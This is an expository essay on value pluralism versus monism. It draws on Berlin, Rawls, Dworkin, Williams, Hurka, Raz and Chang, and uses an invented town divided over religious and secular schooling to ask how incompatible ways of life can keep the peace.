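# Value Pluralism and Peace Between Incompatible Ways of Life

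## Values, ways of life and the question of peace between them

Value pluralism is the view that there are several ultimate values, which can conflict and do not reduce to one another or to a higher value. Value monism holds that there is only one ultimate value, and that every other good thing is good because it amounts to that value or contributes to it. The dispute matters for politics because, if the pluralists are right, two groups can build their lives around incompatible goods without either having picked a false one. Further inquiry may then never bring them to agree, and they still have to live under one set of laws.

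Isaiah Berlin (1909–97), a Riga-born historian of ideas who taught at Oxford, did most to make the view known. He gave his most concentrated statement of it in a prize address in Turin, which The New York Review of Books printed in March 1988. He was not the first to hold it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, the American philosopher Sterling Lamprecht had apparently put forward an ethical doctrine under the name of pluralism in two articles of 1920 and 1921, in language so close to Berlin's that some influence seems likely.

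### A town that disagrees about its schools

Suppose a devout community and a secular majority share a town. The devout believe a good life is lived under religious law, while the majority believe it is one a person has chosen. The two groups trade with each other and vote in the same elections, but they quarrel over how children should be schooled. The devout want their children to spend most of the day on scripture and the law, with teachers from the community, so that the law is second nature before a child is old enough to drift away from it. The majority want every child in the town to learn how other people live and to gain the skills to live that way, because a child who has seen only one way of life has not chosen it. Each side thinks the other's school would harm the children in it.

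The town is invented, but similar disputes occur in real life. In *Political Liberalism*, the American philosopher John Rawls (2005) gives public support for church schools as an example of a highly contested issue, where each side is likely to start doubting the other's loyalty to basic constitutional values. More money or better teaching methods would not end such a dispute. Berlin remarked that where everyone accepts the same goals, only problems of means remain, and technique can solve those. The town could settle its class sizes that way, but not its disagreement about what a school is for.

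A *value*, as Berlin used the word, is an end that people pursue for its own sake. Knowledge, piety and freedom are ends for people who care about them in that way, while a school bus is a means to other ends. Philosophers also use the word more broadly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006). Some take the basic values to be principles of action, others goods in the world such as friendship or beauty, and others traits of character. On any of these views, one can ask whether there is one ultimate value or several.

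A *conception of the good* is a person's or a group's view of what makes a life worth living. *Conception of the good* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, gives Rawls's technical definition, "an ordered family of final ends and aims". Because the ends are ordered, both groups in the town may care about obedience to a just law and about a child's independence, yet hold different conceptions of the good because they rank the two differently. Rawls also tied a person's conception of the good to the plan of life that the person would choose with full information and under ideal conditions for deliberation. The plainer definition leaves out this condition, which the devout might object to because they do not think of the law as something they chose.

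A *way of life* is a conception of the good as a community practises it, with its customs and institutions. Berlin drew the idea from the eighteenth-century writers Giambattista Vico and Johann Gottfried Herder. Vico looked for a society's picture of the world in its language, worship and institutions, while Herder looked for it in everything, including clothes, songs and food. Schools are among the most important of these institutions because communities use them to pass their way of life to the next generation.

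The step from values to whole ways of life is less secure than Berlin sometimes made it look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on him notes that it is not clear how the value of an entire culture follows logically from the value of, say, freedom, or whether a culture has worth of its own or is only a collection of separate values. Someone could accept that liberty and equality conflict and still doubt that two ways of life are completely incompatible, since each contains many values and shares most of them with others. Berlin himself warned against dramatising the incompatibility and pointed to the wide agreement among societies about right and wrong.

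Even so, the two groups in the town disagree about more than how to divide the school day. Thomas Nagel, in *Pluralism and Coherence*, separates values that merely interfere with each other from values that condemn each other. A career and a family compete for the same evenings, but nobody concludes that either is bad. Christian humility and the pagan virtues of assertion and power condemn each other, because each, taken seriously, makes the other a vice. The school quarrel is of this second kind, so a better timetable would not resolve it. The devout believe that teaching children to pick their own law is teaching disobedience, while the majority believe that training children to obey before they can judge wrongs them.

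### Monism and its three assumptions

Berlin reported that as a student he found the same "Platonic ideal" under almost everything he read, from the Stoics and the revealed religions to the eighteenth-century hope for a science of society. He broke it into three assumptions:

1. Every genuine question has one true answer, and all other answers are errors.
2. There is a dependable path to the true answers.
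3. The true answers all fit together into a single whole, because one truth cannot be incompatible with another.

On these assumptions, moral inquiry resembles a jigsaw puzzle, to use Berlin's image, and the finished picture is the perfect life. People who believed in the puzzle could allow that human beings are too weak or too corrupt to complete it, in which case angels or God would know the answer. Hegel and Marx gave up the idea of timeless answers, but as Berlin read them, they still expected history to pass through conflict to a final harmony. Applied to the town, the assumptions imply that there is a correct way to school a child, that someone could in principle find it, and that adopting it would sacrifice nothing of real value.

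Berlin came to deny all three, most forcefully the third, and his pluralism begins with that last denial. "Some among the Great Goods cannot live together," he said in the Turin address. He first got this idea from Machiavelli, who thought that a state on the Roman model needs proud and forceful citizens and that people who live by Christian humility will not build one. Machiavelli offered no higher standard for choosing between the two moralities.

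The denial must be stated carefully because the assumption is about truths, while Berlin's examples are about goals. A pluralist can accept both "mercy is good" and "strict justice is good", since the two statements do not contradict each other. But no judge can show full mercy and strict justice in the same case. For the pluralist, a person who knew every truth about what is good still could not fit every good into one life or one society.

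Someone who believes in only one ultimate value can also face conflicts between goods. A hedonist, for whom that value is pleasure, may have to choose between a concert and a dinner on the same night, but measures both by pleasure and gives up only a smaller amount of the same thing. Pluralists add that the conflicting goods are different at the most basic level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this *foundational* pluralism, to distinguish it from the uncontroversial claim that many kinds of thing are good. The philosopher G. E. Moore accepted that claim but was still a monist, because he thought that all good things share one property, goodness, in different amounts. Berlin also called ultimate values incommensurable. He seems to have meant that they have no common unit of measurement, which leaves open whether people can compare them in some other way.

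Relativism is the view that values are valid only relative to a culture, an outlook or a taste. Berlin illustrated it with a person who likes coffee, meets someone who likes champagne, and thinks there is no more to say. Pluralists hold that the ends in question really are good and that outsiders can come to understand why. As Weinstock (1998) explains in *Moral pluralism*, they also hold that there are rational limits on what can count as a moral value. Some of Berlin's critics have nonetheless doubted that the two views are distinct.

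### Three claims about disagreement

Writers on this subject often fail to distinguish three claims: that people disagree about the good, that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about it, and that there really are several ultimate goods. Evidence for one claim often doesn't support the others.

People hold different conceptions of the good. This observation is called the *fact of diversity*, and nobody in the debate denies it. Yumatle (2015), in *Pluralism*, treats it as the common starting point for monists, relativists and sceptics, who each explain it differently. Listing the world's different customs therefore does little to show that value pluralism is true. The head of a religious school, for example, can accept that most of the neighbours disagree and attribute this to their upbringing.

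*Reasonable disagreement* is disagreement that persists among sincere, competent people who reason well. To expect it is to predict that more time, evidence and good faith will not produce a consensus on how to live. Rawls recast his political philosophy around this prediction, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* describes the condition he had in mind as "effectively permanent" in modern societies. *Illusions of Difference?* (Young 2002) quotes a starker version from the philosopher Charles Larmore: "on matters of supreme importance, reason is not likely to bring us together". Larmore's explanation is that conceptions of the good come with their own structures of purposes and activities, so people who hold different ones lack a shared method for deciding between them. A person can accept this without becoming a sceptic. A mother in the devout community can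 believe that experience and reflection support her view better than her neighbour's, and still expect the neighbour to go on rejecting it for reasons that are not stupid.

*Value pluralism* is a claim about value, and its truth does not depend on whether people disagree. Rawls obscured the distinction between value pluralism and disagreement by calling lasting disagreement "reasonable pluralism". Larmore (1994), in *Pluralism and Reasonable Disagreement*, finds this use of the word misleading, though he does not think Rawls himself was confused. Larmore points out that pluralists in the strict sense agree with one another that different ideals have independent worth.

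Value pluralism and reasonable disagreement can each exist without the other. Even if monism is true, the one true answer about how to live might be so hard to establish that careful people reasonably disagree about it and never converge, as happens with some questions in history. Or a whole society might come to accept value pluralism, and its members would then live differently without disagreeing about what is good. Johannsen (2021) notes that the political theorist George Crowder has claimed that value pluralism implies reasonable disagreement, while Larmore tentatively grants only that it may help explain it. Larmore's weaker claim is easier to defend. If ultimate goods have no common unit, one would expect competent people to weigh them differently, but a society whose members all accept pluralism and live contentedly with it is at least conceivable.

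Possibly nobody in the town is a value pluralist. The devout think there is one right way to live, and many in the majority may be just as single-minded about choice. If value pluralism is true, what each group prizes is worth prizing, but a group is wrong if it thinks nothing else is. An outsider who offers pluralism as the basis for a settlement is therefore asking the devout to give up part of their creed. Young reports that this is why Larmore thinks basing a political order on pluralism adds another side to the dispute it was supposed to resolve. Asking people only to expect reasonable disagreement demands less of them, though some of the devout will refuse that too.

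### What "peace" can mean

If the third assumption of monism were true, the town could at least hope that patience would end the quarrel, because the right way to school a child would turn out to fit with everything else that either group rightly cares about. Without that assumption, the town has to find another basis for the terms of peace.

Berlin thought monism dangerous as well as false. He argued that someone who is certain of the only path to a perfect society has no reason to think any sacrifice too great, and he blamed this certainty for much of the mass killing of the twentieth century. The historical argument has some force, but monism can make violence tempting without logically requiring it. A monist may believe that forced worship is worthless and so leave the neighbours alone. Pluralists can also come into conflict, since two groups that fully recognise the worth of each other's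 values can still fight over a school building.

In its narrowest sense, peace is the absence of violence. For example, nobody in the town smashes the school's windows or beats up a teacher. The Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung (1969), in *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research*, called this "negative peace", the absence of violence committed by an identifiable person. He thought it was too little to aim for, because "highly unacceptable social orders" could achieve it. He also described "positive peace", or social justice, which is the absence of *structural violence*. Structural violence is harm with no identifiable attacker, which institutions do by leaving people worse off in body or mind than the knowledge and resources of their time allow.

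Galtung's positive peace is an ideal of justice more than of coexistence, and it is hard to apply to the cases at issue here, because judging that a life falls short of its potential requires knowing which potentials count. His rough guide was to count those that nearly everyone values. He would speak of violence if fewer people learned to read than could have, but not if fewer became Christians than could have. He admitted that the guide was "by no means satisfactory". One could use it to condemn a school in the town that left its pupils illiterate, but not to settle the town's actual dispute, which is whether a child is stunted by a childhood spent on the law or by one spent without it.

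Peace can also mean a stable order. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes compared war to bad weather, which is more than a shower or two. He wrote that war is the known disposition to fight "during all the time there is no assurance to the contrary", and that all other time is peace. By this standard, a quiet year in the town is not peace if each group expects the other to seize the schools by force as soon as it can.

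Philosophers disagree about what provides the assurance. Hobbes looked to a common power strong enough to keep everyone in awe. Rawls (1987) argued in *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* that terms based only on self-interest or group interest cannot be stable, because they depend on circumstances that happen to favour them. He later described groups that accept democracy only while their doctrine keeps its numbers and influence, and that are prepared to resist the law if the doctrine declines, even though all their liberties are secure. If the devout in the town behaved like this, a few years of young people drifting from the faith could undo a settlement that had looked solid.

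In its most demanding sense, peace is mutual acceptance. In *Relational peace practices*, Jarstad, Söderström and Åkebo define peace as a relationship in which two parties deliberate and cooperate without either dominating the other, recognise and trust each other, and see each other as fellows or friends. In the town, parents from both groups would talk about the schools before a vote, and the losers would not conclude that their neighbours despised them. This acceptance is of people rather than their ways of life, so the devout could trust their secular neighbours and still think those neighbours live badly.

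Stable order and mutual acceptance do not always occur together. Groups who never enter each other's houses can keep a secure settlement for generations, and neighbours can be fond of one another in a town whose institutions are about to fail. Berlin's modest hopes were first to prevent extremes of suffering, and then to maintain an "uneasy equilibrium" that would always be under threat and in need of repair. In the town, this equilibrium might be a bargain over the schools that neither group likes much and both expect to renegotiate every few years.

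## Arguments that there is more than one ultimate value, and the replies

Pluralists think there may be no single right way to school a child, because the goods on each side are separate at the most basic level. Anyone who believes there is one will see Berlin's uneasy equilibrium as a stopgap until the town finds it. To make their case, pluralists have to show more than that many things are good.

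The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on value pluralism uses the term *non-foundational* pluralism for the view that people choose among many values, all of which may be good only because they contribute to one deeper value. A hedonist can accept this view, holding that the beauty produced by painting and the knowledge produced by reading both matter because of the pleasure they bring. Foundational pluralists deny that there is any such deeper value. Blum (2023), in *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism*, draws the distinction in terms of explanation, defining a value as fundamental if it does not hold in virtue of any other value. A hedonist will ultimately explain a vase's beauty in terms of pleasure, while a foundational pluralist may cite its shape and colour but no further value.

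Some theories are hard to classify as monist or pluralist. "Well-being" sounds like one value, but a philosopher who uses the word for a list of pleasure, health and achievement is a pluralist. Judith Jarvis Thomson doubted that even Moore's single property of goodness exists. Moore had said that "Books are good" is intelligible but false, because some books are very bad. Thomson replied that a book can be bad to read or bad for teaching philosophy, but that nobody thinks some books are just plain bad things. If everything good is good in some particular way, there is no single property of goodness that all good things share.

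### Goods that exclude each other

Berlin argued from the conflict between values. In an address that The New York Review of Books printed, he called it a truism that nobody will ever achieve a world containing every good, and made the further claim that the idea of such a world is "conceptually incoherent". Justice and mercy illustrate this claim. With more money a town could build both a hospital and a library, but no amount of money would let a judge impose the whole of a sentence and remit half of it. A world without crime would not reconcile justice and mercy either, since nobody there would have occasion to punish or pardon. Berlin answered that anyone who insists the two are in harmony in a perfect world must mean something else by the words.

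Berlin's reading of Machiavelli supports the same point. The Roman virtues include courage in adversity, and the Christian ones include the acceptance of suffering. We can imagine a world with no invaders, where the humble are as safe as the proud, but it would lack the adversity that Roman courage requires. In *Conflicts of values*, the English philosopher Bernard Williams agreed with Berlin that we cannot conceive of people getting rid of all conflict between values without losing something of value.

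The argument proves less than Berlin wanted. A monist could grant that justice and mercy exclude each other and add that both matter only for the well-being they produce. Berlin held that each value binds people on its own terms and not by serving another, but this is the pluralist conclusion itself, and conflict between values is not enough to prove it. Nor does Machiavelli's silence about a higher standard show that there is none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Berlin, he acknowledged that Machiavelli was really a dualist.

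Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, rejected an earlier premise of the argument, that values conflict at all. In *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011) he defended what he called "full value holism", on which, as Carl Knight quotes him, "there are no genuine conflicts in value". Dworkin told a Carnegie Council (2011) audience that liberty and equality "can't conflict", because understanding either one involves working it out together with the other. He compared this to solving simultaneous equations. Liberty might mean, for instance, the freedom to do what you want with what is morally yours. Taxing the rich would then not reduce their liberty if the tax took only what justice assigns to other people.

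His treatment of economic equality is an example of this method. A government, he argued, must show equal concern for everyone's fate and also respect people's responsibility for their own lives. If it collected all the money each year and redistributed it equally, decisions about work and saving would become pointless. If it left everything to the market, disabled people would suffer for something they never chose. Dworkin's solution was to ask what insurance people would buy if they all had equal wealth and faced equal risks. They would insure against disaster, but not against ever earning less than anyone else, because that premium would leave them nothing to live on. The government should collect those premiums as taxes and pay out the benefits. If the scheme works, equality as Dworkin understands it does not require equal incomes, so it can be fully achieved even when incomes differ.

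The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Justice for Hedgehogs* applies Dworkin's view to a smaller case, in which a colleague asks what you think of her disappointing manuscript. Honesty and kindness seem to conflict. On Dworkin's account, they do not conflict until you have settled what each requires here, and you may find that false praise would be patronising, and so not kind. The review also raises the obvious objection that one can always make values agree by tailoring their definitions. Dworkin anticipated this and compared himself to Procrustes, who stretched his guests to fit the bed. In his defence, he invited people to follow the interpretations and see whether they convince.

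Some apparent conflicts between values do disappear on inspection. A bully, for example, plausibly loses no liberty worth having when the law restrains him. But Dworkin's general reason for expecting all values to harmonize is weaker than his examples. He held that there are no special moral facts for our judgments to match, so a moral conviction can be supported only by its fit with our other convictions. Even if that is right, a person can believe without contradiction that mercy and strict justice are both good and that they conflict. Dworkin can rule this out only by requiring that values actively support one another, and a pluralist has no reason to accept that stronger requirement. Blum lists Dworkin among the few contemporary monists, but his view is not clearly monist, because a network of mutually supporting values need not rest on a single value.

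Dworkin would not have promised the town an agreement, because he thought that responsible people who each build a perfectly integrated view will often end up with different ones. The secular majority might conclude that real piety has to be freely chosen, and so their school never conflicts with true religion. The devout would reply, and Berlin would agree, that this is no longer what they mean by piety.

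### Regret after the right choice

Williams and the American philosopher Michael Stocker popularized the argument that if it can be rational to regret a correct choice, there must be more than one ultimate value. Blum explains it with the case of a mayor who decides to build a road through a forest to relieve her town of terrible traffic. She has weighed everything properly and the decision is correct, but she still regrets losing the forest. On a monist view, the better option simply contains more of the one thing that matters, and regretting it would be like regretting that you took the larger of two piles of money. So if her regret is rational, the forest must have had a different kind of value, which the road's benefits outweigh but do not replace.

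Thomas Hurka (1996) argued that it can be reasonable to regret a lost good simply because it is another *instance* of good, even if it is not another kind. Suppose you can give ten units of pleasure to Ben or five to Ann, and you rightly choose Ben. Ann's five units are not contained in Ben's ten, so there is a real loss, although pleasure is the only value involved. Hurka said the same of choosing between a pleasure now and a pleasure later, or between the pleasure of eating bagels and that of discussing philosophy. The examples rest on a general principle that we should care about each good in proportion to how good it is. You ought to want Ann's pleasure somewhat before the choice and be somewhat sorry afterwards that she went without, and you can do both without thinking that her pleasure is a different sort of thing from Ben's.

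Stocker (1996) agreed that this regret is rational but thought that Hurka had tacitly assumed pluralism. He could not see how anyone could rationally regret watching *Fargo* at the 68th Street cinema instead of getting exactly the same pleasure from it at the one on 83rd Street. Ann and Ben differ in a way that the cinemas do not, he argued, because each person matters separately. A theory on which it matters who gets the pleasure, and not only how much there is, therefore already recognises more than one value. Hurka answered that this begs the question. For him a theory is monist if it gives one uniform explanation of why all good things are good, whatever it says about distributing them. He added that a concern for who gets what might come from valuing equality as well as pleasure. That theory is simpler than Stocker's, but it is not monist because it has two goods.

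The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Hurka can explain regret but not *moral* regret. A strict hedonist who cares about Ann can reasonably feel sorry for her. But in this theory the moral value is pleasure, not Ann's pleasure in particular, and the choice produced as much pleasure as possible, so nothing of moral importance was lost. Blum similarly distinguishes regretting the situation, in which somebody had to go without, from regretting the choice. Monists can easily explain the first, but Williams and Stocker were concerned with the second.

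A monist can still insist that moral regret over a correct choice is a confusion, perhaps the after-effect of emotional attachment. Blum objects that an observer with no attachment to the forest would also think the mayor had something to regret. Many people will share that reaction, but a monist who lacks it has not contradicted herself. Brad Hooker (1996) concluded from the exchange that rational regret alone does not entail pluralism, and this seems right. A commentary in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service, which hosted the debate, describes Hurka himself as a moderate pluralist who thought this was a bad argument for pluralism.

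Some pluralists have also argued from weakness of will, which is knowingly choosing the worse option. Martha Nussbaum and David Wiggins thought that only pluralism makes this intelligible. They reasoned that nobody would knowingly choose less of a good over more of it, but a person might be attracted by a different kind of good. Stocker, a committed pluralist, rejected the argument. A hedonist can know that one evening would be more pleasant and still choose the other because it is unusual. So even if there is only one ultimate value, people can be attracted by something other than that value.

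### Goods that no amount of another can outweigh

John Stuart Mill held that no quantity of bodily pleasure can make up for the loss of the higher pleasures of the intellect. The philosopher James Griffin similarly observed that informed people rank a certain amount of life at a very high level above any amount at a very low level. This looks like evidence for pluralism, because if a doughnut and a great novel gave you different quantities of the same thing, enough doughnuts should outweigh the novel.

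Monists usually reply by appealing to *diminishing marginal value*, the tendency of each extra helping to add less than the last. Suppose that reading the novel is worth 20 units of well-being and the first doughnut is worth 8. If each further doughnut adds half as much as the one before, the total rises from 8 to 12, 14, 15 and 15.5, and approaches 16 but never reaches it. No number of doughnuts is then worth as much as the novel, even though the value of both is measured on the same scale.

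This works only if the value of each extra doughnut falls quickly enough. If the second doughnut adds half of 8, the third a third of 8, the fourth a quarter and so on, each adds less than the one before, but the total has no ceiling and passes 20 at the seventh doughnut. The monist therefore needs a reason to expect a ceiling. Within one sitting, there is a ceiling because people get sick of doughnuts. The reason is less obvious for one doughnut a day over fifty years, since the appetite comes back overnight. The monist then has to say that the enjoyment itself counts for less as it accumulates. Someone whose ultimate value is well-being can say this, perhaps because a life full of snacks becomes monotonous, but a hedonist who counts only the quantity of pleasure has to count every unit of it equally.

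Griffin thought that some of our rankings hold even if we never tire of the lower-ranked thing. A person might judge that "no increase in that kind of value, even if constant and positive" could overtake a certain amount of another. If each doughnut adds the same amount of value, however small, enough doughnuts must eventually exceed any fixed total, so a person who makes Griffin's judgment cannot be adding up units of a single value. Monists can reply that the judgment is unreliable, since nobody has a good grasp of what a million of anything would be like.

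Monists can also give up the assumption that the one value varies only in amount. Mill can be read this way. He wrote that the higher of two pleasures is the one that people who know both would prefer. If those judges merely detect which pleasures are higher, there seem to be at least two kinds of good, but if their preference makes a pleasure valuable, there is one value with many bearers. Blum defends the view that pleasure is the only fundamental value but comes in species, much as squares are a species of rectangle. The pleasure of eating ice cream has a particular feel, which can matter to a choice without being a further ultimate value. He admits that such a monist still has to explain why one species outweighs another. He suggests that a full understanding of pleasure would show this, but that does not yet explain it. He also finds it hard to believe that the difference between understanding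 the universe and performing a selfless act is only a difference between two qualities of pleasure.

### Goods that call for different responses

Elizabeth Anderson and Christine Swanton argue from the different ways people respond to what they value. We try to produce more of some goods, but we respect, protect, love or leave alone others. Swanton argues that a monist can explain these differences only by degrees of value, as though things that deserve love had more value than things that deserve respect. Anderson's example is parental love. Parents do not regard their children as an "aggregate child collective" whose total value they should maximise. If they did, they would have to be willing to sacrifice one child for a large enough gain to the others. Instead, they owe each child its due. Anderson and Swanton conclude that if the right responses to goods are irreducibly different, the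 values behind them are too.

Monists can answer by distinguishing what makes an action right from how people should decide what to do. A consequentialist may hold that the right action is the one with the best results, and still advise parents never to think about results when they are with their children, because children do badly when their parents calculate. On this view, parental love is the best policy for realising the one value. This explains most of what loving parents do, but it fits their reasons less well. A parent who refuses to trade one child's life for a gain to the others doesn't usually think of the refusal as a policy that has the best results on average.

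Anderson and Swanton's last step is also open to question, because a single value can call for several responses. A journalist who cares about truth will refuse to print a lie and may also campaign for laws that make lying harder. The variety of responses is good evidence that maximising value is not the only thing to do with it, but weaker evidence that there is more than one value.

### Whether simplicity favours monism

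None of these arguments forces a monist to give up monism, so monists often add that their theory is simpler. Ben Bradley argues that the advantage is one of explanation. Given a list of values such as knowledge, friendship and beauty, it is natural to ask why each item is on it. A monist can answer, for example, that they all contribute to well-being, but a foundational pluralist has no answer.

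Patricia Marino replies that an explanation is not better just because it has fewer principles. If there are several values, the true explanation mentions several. Her reply does not show that there are several, but it does show that simplicity can't settle the question in advance. Bradley's question also applies to the monist, who has to say what makes well-being a value and will presumably answer that it just is. The monist leaves one thing unexplained where the pluralist leaves a few, which is an advantage only if the one value explains the rest of the list as well as the pluralist's values would. Blum adds that this kind of simplicity matters only for things that nothing else explains. If values depend on natural facts about people and the world, as many philosophers think, a theory with five values is no worse in this respect than a theory with one.

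Blum concludes that moderate forms of both pluralism and monism remain defensible. That is a fair summary of what anyone has proved, but ordinary experience favors pluralism. The monist has to explain away the examples of the forest, the novel and the parent separately, and each explanation leaves something out.

### Whether pluralism is relativism under another name

Another objection is that pluralism is indistinguishable from relativism. The political philosopher Leo Strauss said this of Berlin's view in 1961, and the historian Arnaldo Momigliano raised the same worry in 1976, in a review of Berlin's book on Vico and Herder for The New York Review of Books. If societies are at their best when they are most fully themselves, Momigliano asked, how can anyone avoid moral relativism? And if there is a standard for all of them, "what right had the Greeks to be Greeks" instead of the reasonable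 men of the Enlightenment? He thought Berlin had found no way to reconcile cultural pluralism with absolute values.

Berlin answered him in the Turin address with the idea of a *human horizon*, the limit of what one human being can recognise as an end for another. The ends people can live by are many but not infinite, and all of them fall within this horizon. He imagined meeting people who worship trees. If they say the grove is sacred to Athena, or that trees stand for fertility, he can see what they are doing. If they say only that they worship wood because it is wood, he has no idea what they mean. Within the horizon, we can imagine lives we would never choose, as we do when we read Plato or a novel from medieval Japan. Berlin thought relativism would make this kind of understanding impossible.

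That last claim is doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person who takes coffee white can easily understand someone who takes it black, even if there is no reason to prefer either. Relativists can understand each other too. The horizon also tests whether conduct is intelligible, not whether it is acceptable, and the desire to dominate other people is easy to understand. To condemn slavery and the gas chambers, Berlin therefore also relied on a minimum of shared morality without which, he said, societies could scarcely survive. A way of life has to both fall within the horizon and respect that minimum.

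How well this answers Momigliano depends on what Berlin meant by calling values objective. According to the encyclopedia, his work contains two accounts. On the first, liberty is an objective value because it is a fact that certain people care about it and would be miserable without it. This account offers little protection against relativism, since people have also cared about terrible things. On the second, liberty is good for human beings, including those who have never heard it praised, because of what human beings are like. Only the second account gives an outsider grounds for saying that a society is missing something good.

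The political theorist Steven Lukes draws a better contrast with relativism. A relativist removes moral conflict by assigning each value to its own group, "Liberalism for the liberals, cannibalism for the cannibals". A pluralist holds that the competing values have a claim on the same people, so choosing between them means losing something. On Lukes's account, a relativist would tell the town that obedience is good for the devout and independence good for everyone else, while a pluralist would tell both groups that they are giving up something real. Pluralism is also a claim about how many values there are, whereas relativism is about where they hold, so a relativist could believe that each culture has exactly one ultimate value. The objection that pluralism turns into relativism therefore fails, although Berlin's horizon does less to defeat it than he hoped.

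### From many values to many good ways of life

Even if pluralists are right about values, we need several further assumptions to conclude that devout and secular ways of life are both good.

Conflicts between values have to run through whole lives, not only single decisions. A judge can be strict on Monday and merciful on Tuesday. But being at home in a religious law from early childhood takes years of schooling and a community that keeps the law, and a child can't spend those same years sampling the alternatives. The more goods require this kind of upbringing, the more choosing between values means choosing how to live.

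It also matters whether the values in a way of life can be separated. Vico thought that the masters of Homeric Greece were cruel and oppressive to the weak, and that no gentler age could have produced the *Iliad*. Berlin sometimes wrote as though everything in a culture were connected in this way, down to how the Portuguese dance and do their hair. If the values are separable, outsiders can admire some and object to others, and the town's majority could ask for science lessons in the afternoon without attacking everything the devout care about. If they are inseparable, the devout are right to see the science lessons as a threat to their whole way of life.

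A way of life rests on beliefs as well as values, and pluralism does not make those beliefs true. Devout people keep religious law because they think God gave it. An atheist pluralist can admire their learning and their loyalty to one another, but has to think they are mistaken about what they see as the point of keeping it.

Finally, there could be several ultimate values, such as freedom, piety and friendship, and still be one best way to combine them. Berlin concludes that people can live by different ideals without any of them having chosen worse. This requires that at least some combinations are neither better nor worse than each other, which does not follow from there being several ultimate values.

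## When neither of two goods is better and they are not equal

It would be a strange coincidence if two good lives, one spent on scripture and the other on surgery, were exactly equal in value, even if neither is better. Most philosophers who work on the problem have looked for some other relation between such lives, and they disagree about what it is.

### No common unit does not mean no comparison

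The term *incommensurable*, for values with no common unit of measurement, comes from mathematics. The Pythagoreans discovered that if the side of a square is one unit long, no ratio of whole numbers gives the length of its diagonal. According to a legend that the philosopher Ruth Chang recounts in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013), the man who made this public was drowned, by the gods or by his fellow Pythagoreans. Yet the diagonal is clearly longer than the side. Two things are *incomparable* only if no such comparison holds between them.

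We may be able to rank two goods that have no common unit, just as we can tell that a square's diagonal is longer than its side although no unit divides both evenly. In *Hard Choices*, Chang observes that no unit measures what a slice of apple pie and a lifetime achievement each add to a person's well-being, and that the achievement is still clearly better. Someone in the town could hold that piety and professional success have no common unit, and still think that a surgeon who has saved hundreds of people has lived better than a neighbour who attends worship twice a year out of habit. They could not say how many times better the surgeon's life is, because that would require a unit.

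Not everyone uses "incommensurable" and "incomparable" this way. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz treats them as synonyms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two things incommensurable whenever neither is better and they are not equal. Chang reads Berlin as meaning instead that the values cannot all be fully realised together. The differences matter because a person can still choose the better of two options that share no unit of measurement, but might have no basis for choosing between incomparable ones.

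### The small-improvement argument

Raz imagined a person choosing between a successful career as a clarinettist and one as a lawyer, neither of which seems better. If the two were equally good, any improvement to one would make it better than the other. But if the lawyer's salary rises a little, the legal career is better than it was and still doesn't seem better than the musical one.

The argument works for any two options. Call them A and B, and let B+ be a slightly improved version of B.

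1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. B+ is better than B.
3. B+ is not better than A.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than B would also be better than A. B+ would then be better than A, which contradicts step 3. So A and B are not equally good.
5. Therefore A is not better than B, not worse than B, and not equal to B.

Step 4 is hard to dispute, so critics usually question steps 1 and 3. Step 2 also requires the improvement to count by the standard used for the whole comparison. If the question is which career would be more fulfilling, and a higher salary doesn't affect fulfillment, step 2 is false.

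The argument does not presuppose value pluralism. Chang often illustrates it with desserts. Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and finds neither tastier, then adds whipped cream to the pie and still finds neither tastier. A hedonist could accept every step, so the argument does not show that there are several ultimate values, but it does suggest that believing in only one does not guarantee a complete ranking.

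### Four explanations

One objection is that one career is better, or they are exactly equal, and the chooser just can't tell which. Steps 1 and 3 would then show only her ignorance, not a fact about the careers. Chang replies that a person who has just tasted two desserts is the authority on which tastes better to her, so there is no hidden fact for her to miss. If she isn't sure that the cream has improved the pie, she can add a second dollop and some cinnamon. For choices where nobody has this authority, Chang argues that we need only be confident enough given the stakes, like a commuter who is sure enough that she turned off the kitchen lights. This is less convincing for whole lives, where the stakes are high and a twenty-year-old knows little about how either career would go. But more knowledge might not help, since someone who could watch both careers from beginning to end might still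 find neither better.

The philosopher John Broome attributes the difficulty to vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs does not settle the matter, because "bald" has no exact boundary. If "better" is vague in the same way, then one of the three ordinary relations holds between the careers, but it is indeterminate which. Broome also argued that vagueness is incompatible with cases in which none of the three relations holds, and that since vagueness certainly exists, such cases do not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that argument depends on a controversial principle about comparatives, to which several philosophers have offered counterexamples. A simpler argument for the view is that everybody already believes in vagueness, so the view does not posit anything new. Chang objects that if the answer were merely indeterminate,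 it would always be rational to settle it arbitrarily, which misses what makes such choices hard. Broome's defenders could answer that people naturally hesitate to settle a vague question arbitrarily when their whole life depends on it.

Raz takes the small-improvement argument at face value and concludes that the careers are incomparable, because none of the three relations holds between them. He also thinks that some relationships depend on a refusal to compare. Most people would be indignant if offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz's explanation is that regarding companionship and money as incomparable is part of what makes a person capable of companionship. He rejects the explanation that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. Chang objects that Raz's account makes incomparability depend on which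 social conventions a person has joined. Still, the account fits some of the devout in the town, who would be insulted if someone asked how much income would make up for a broken commandment.

Chang herself explains these cases by proposing a fourth way for two things to compare, besides better, worse and equal, which she calls *parity*. If one dessert is better than another, the difference between them has a size and a direction, since it favours one of them. If they are equally good, the difference is zero. If they are on a par, the difference has a size but favours neither. She suggests that this happens when two things are similar in overall value but very different in quality. For example, two student essays might both deserve a B, one being original but poorly developed and the other well written but unoriginal.

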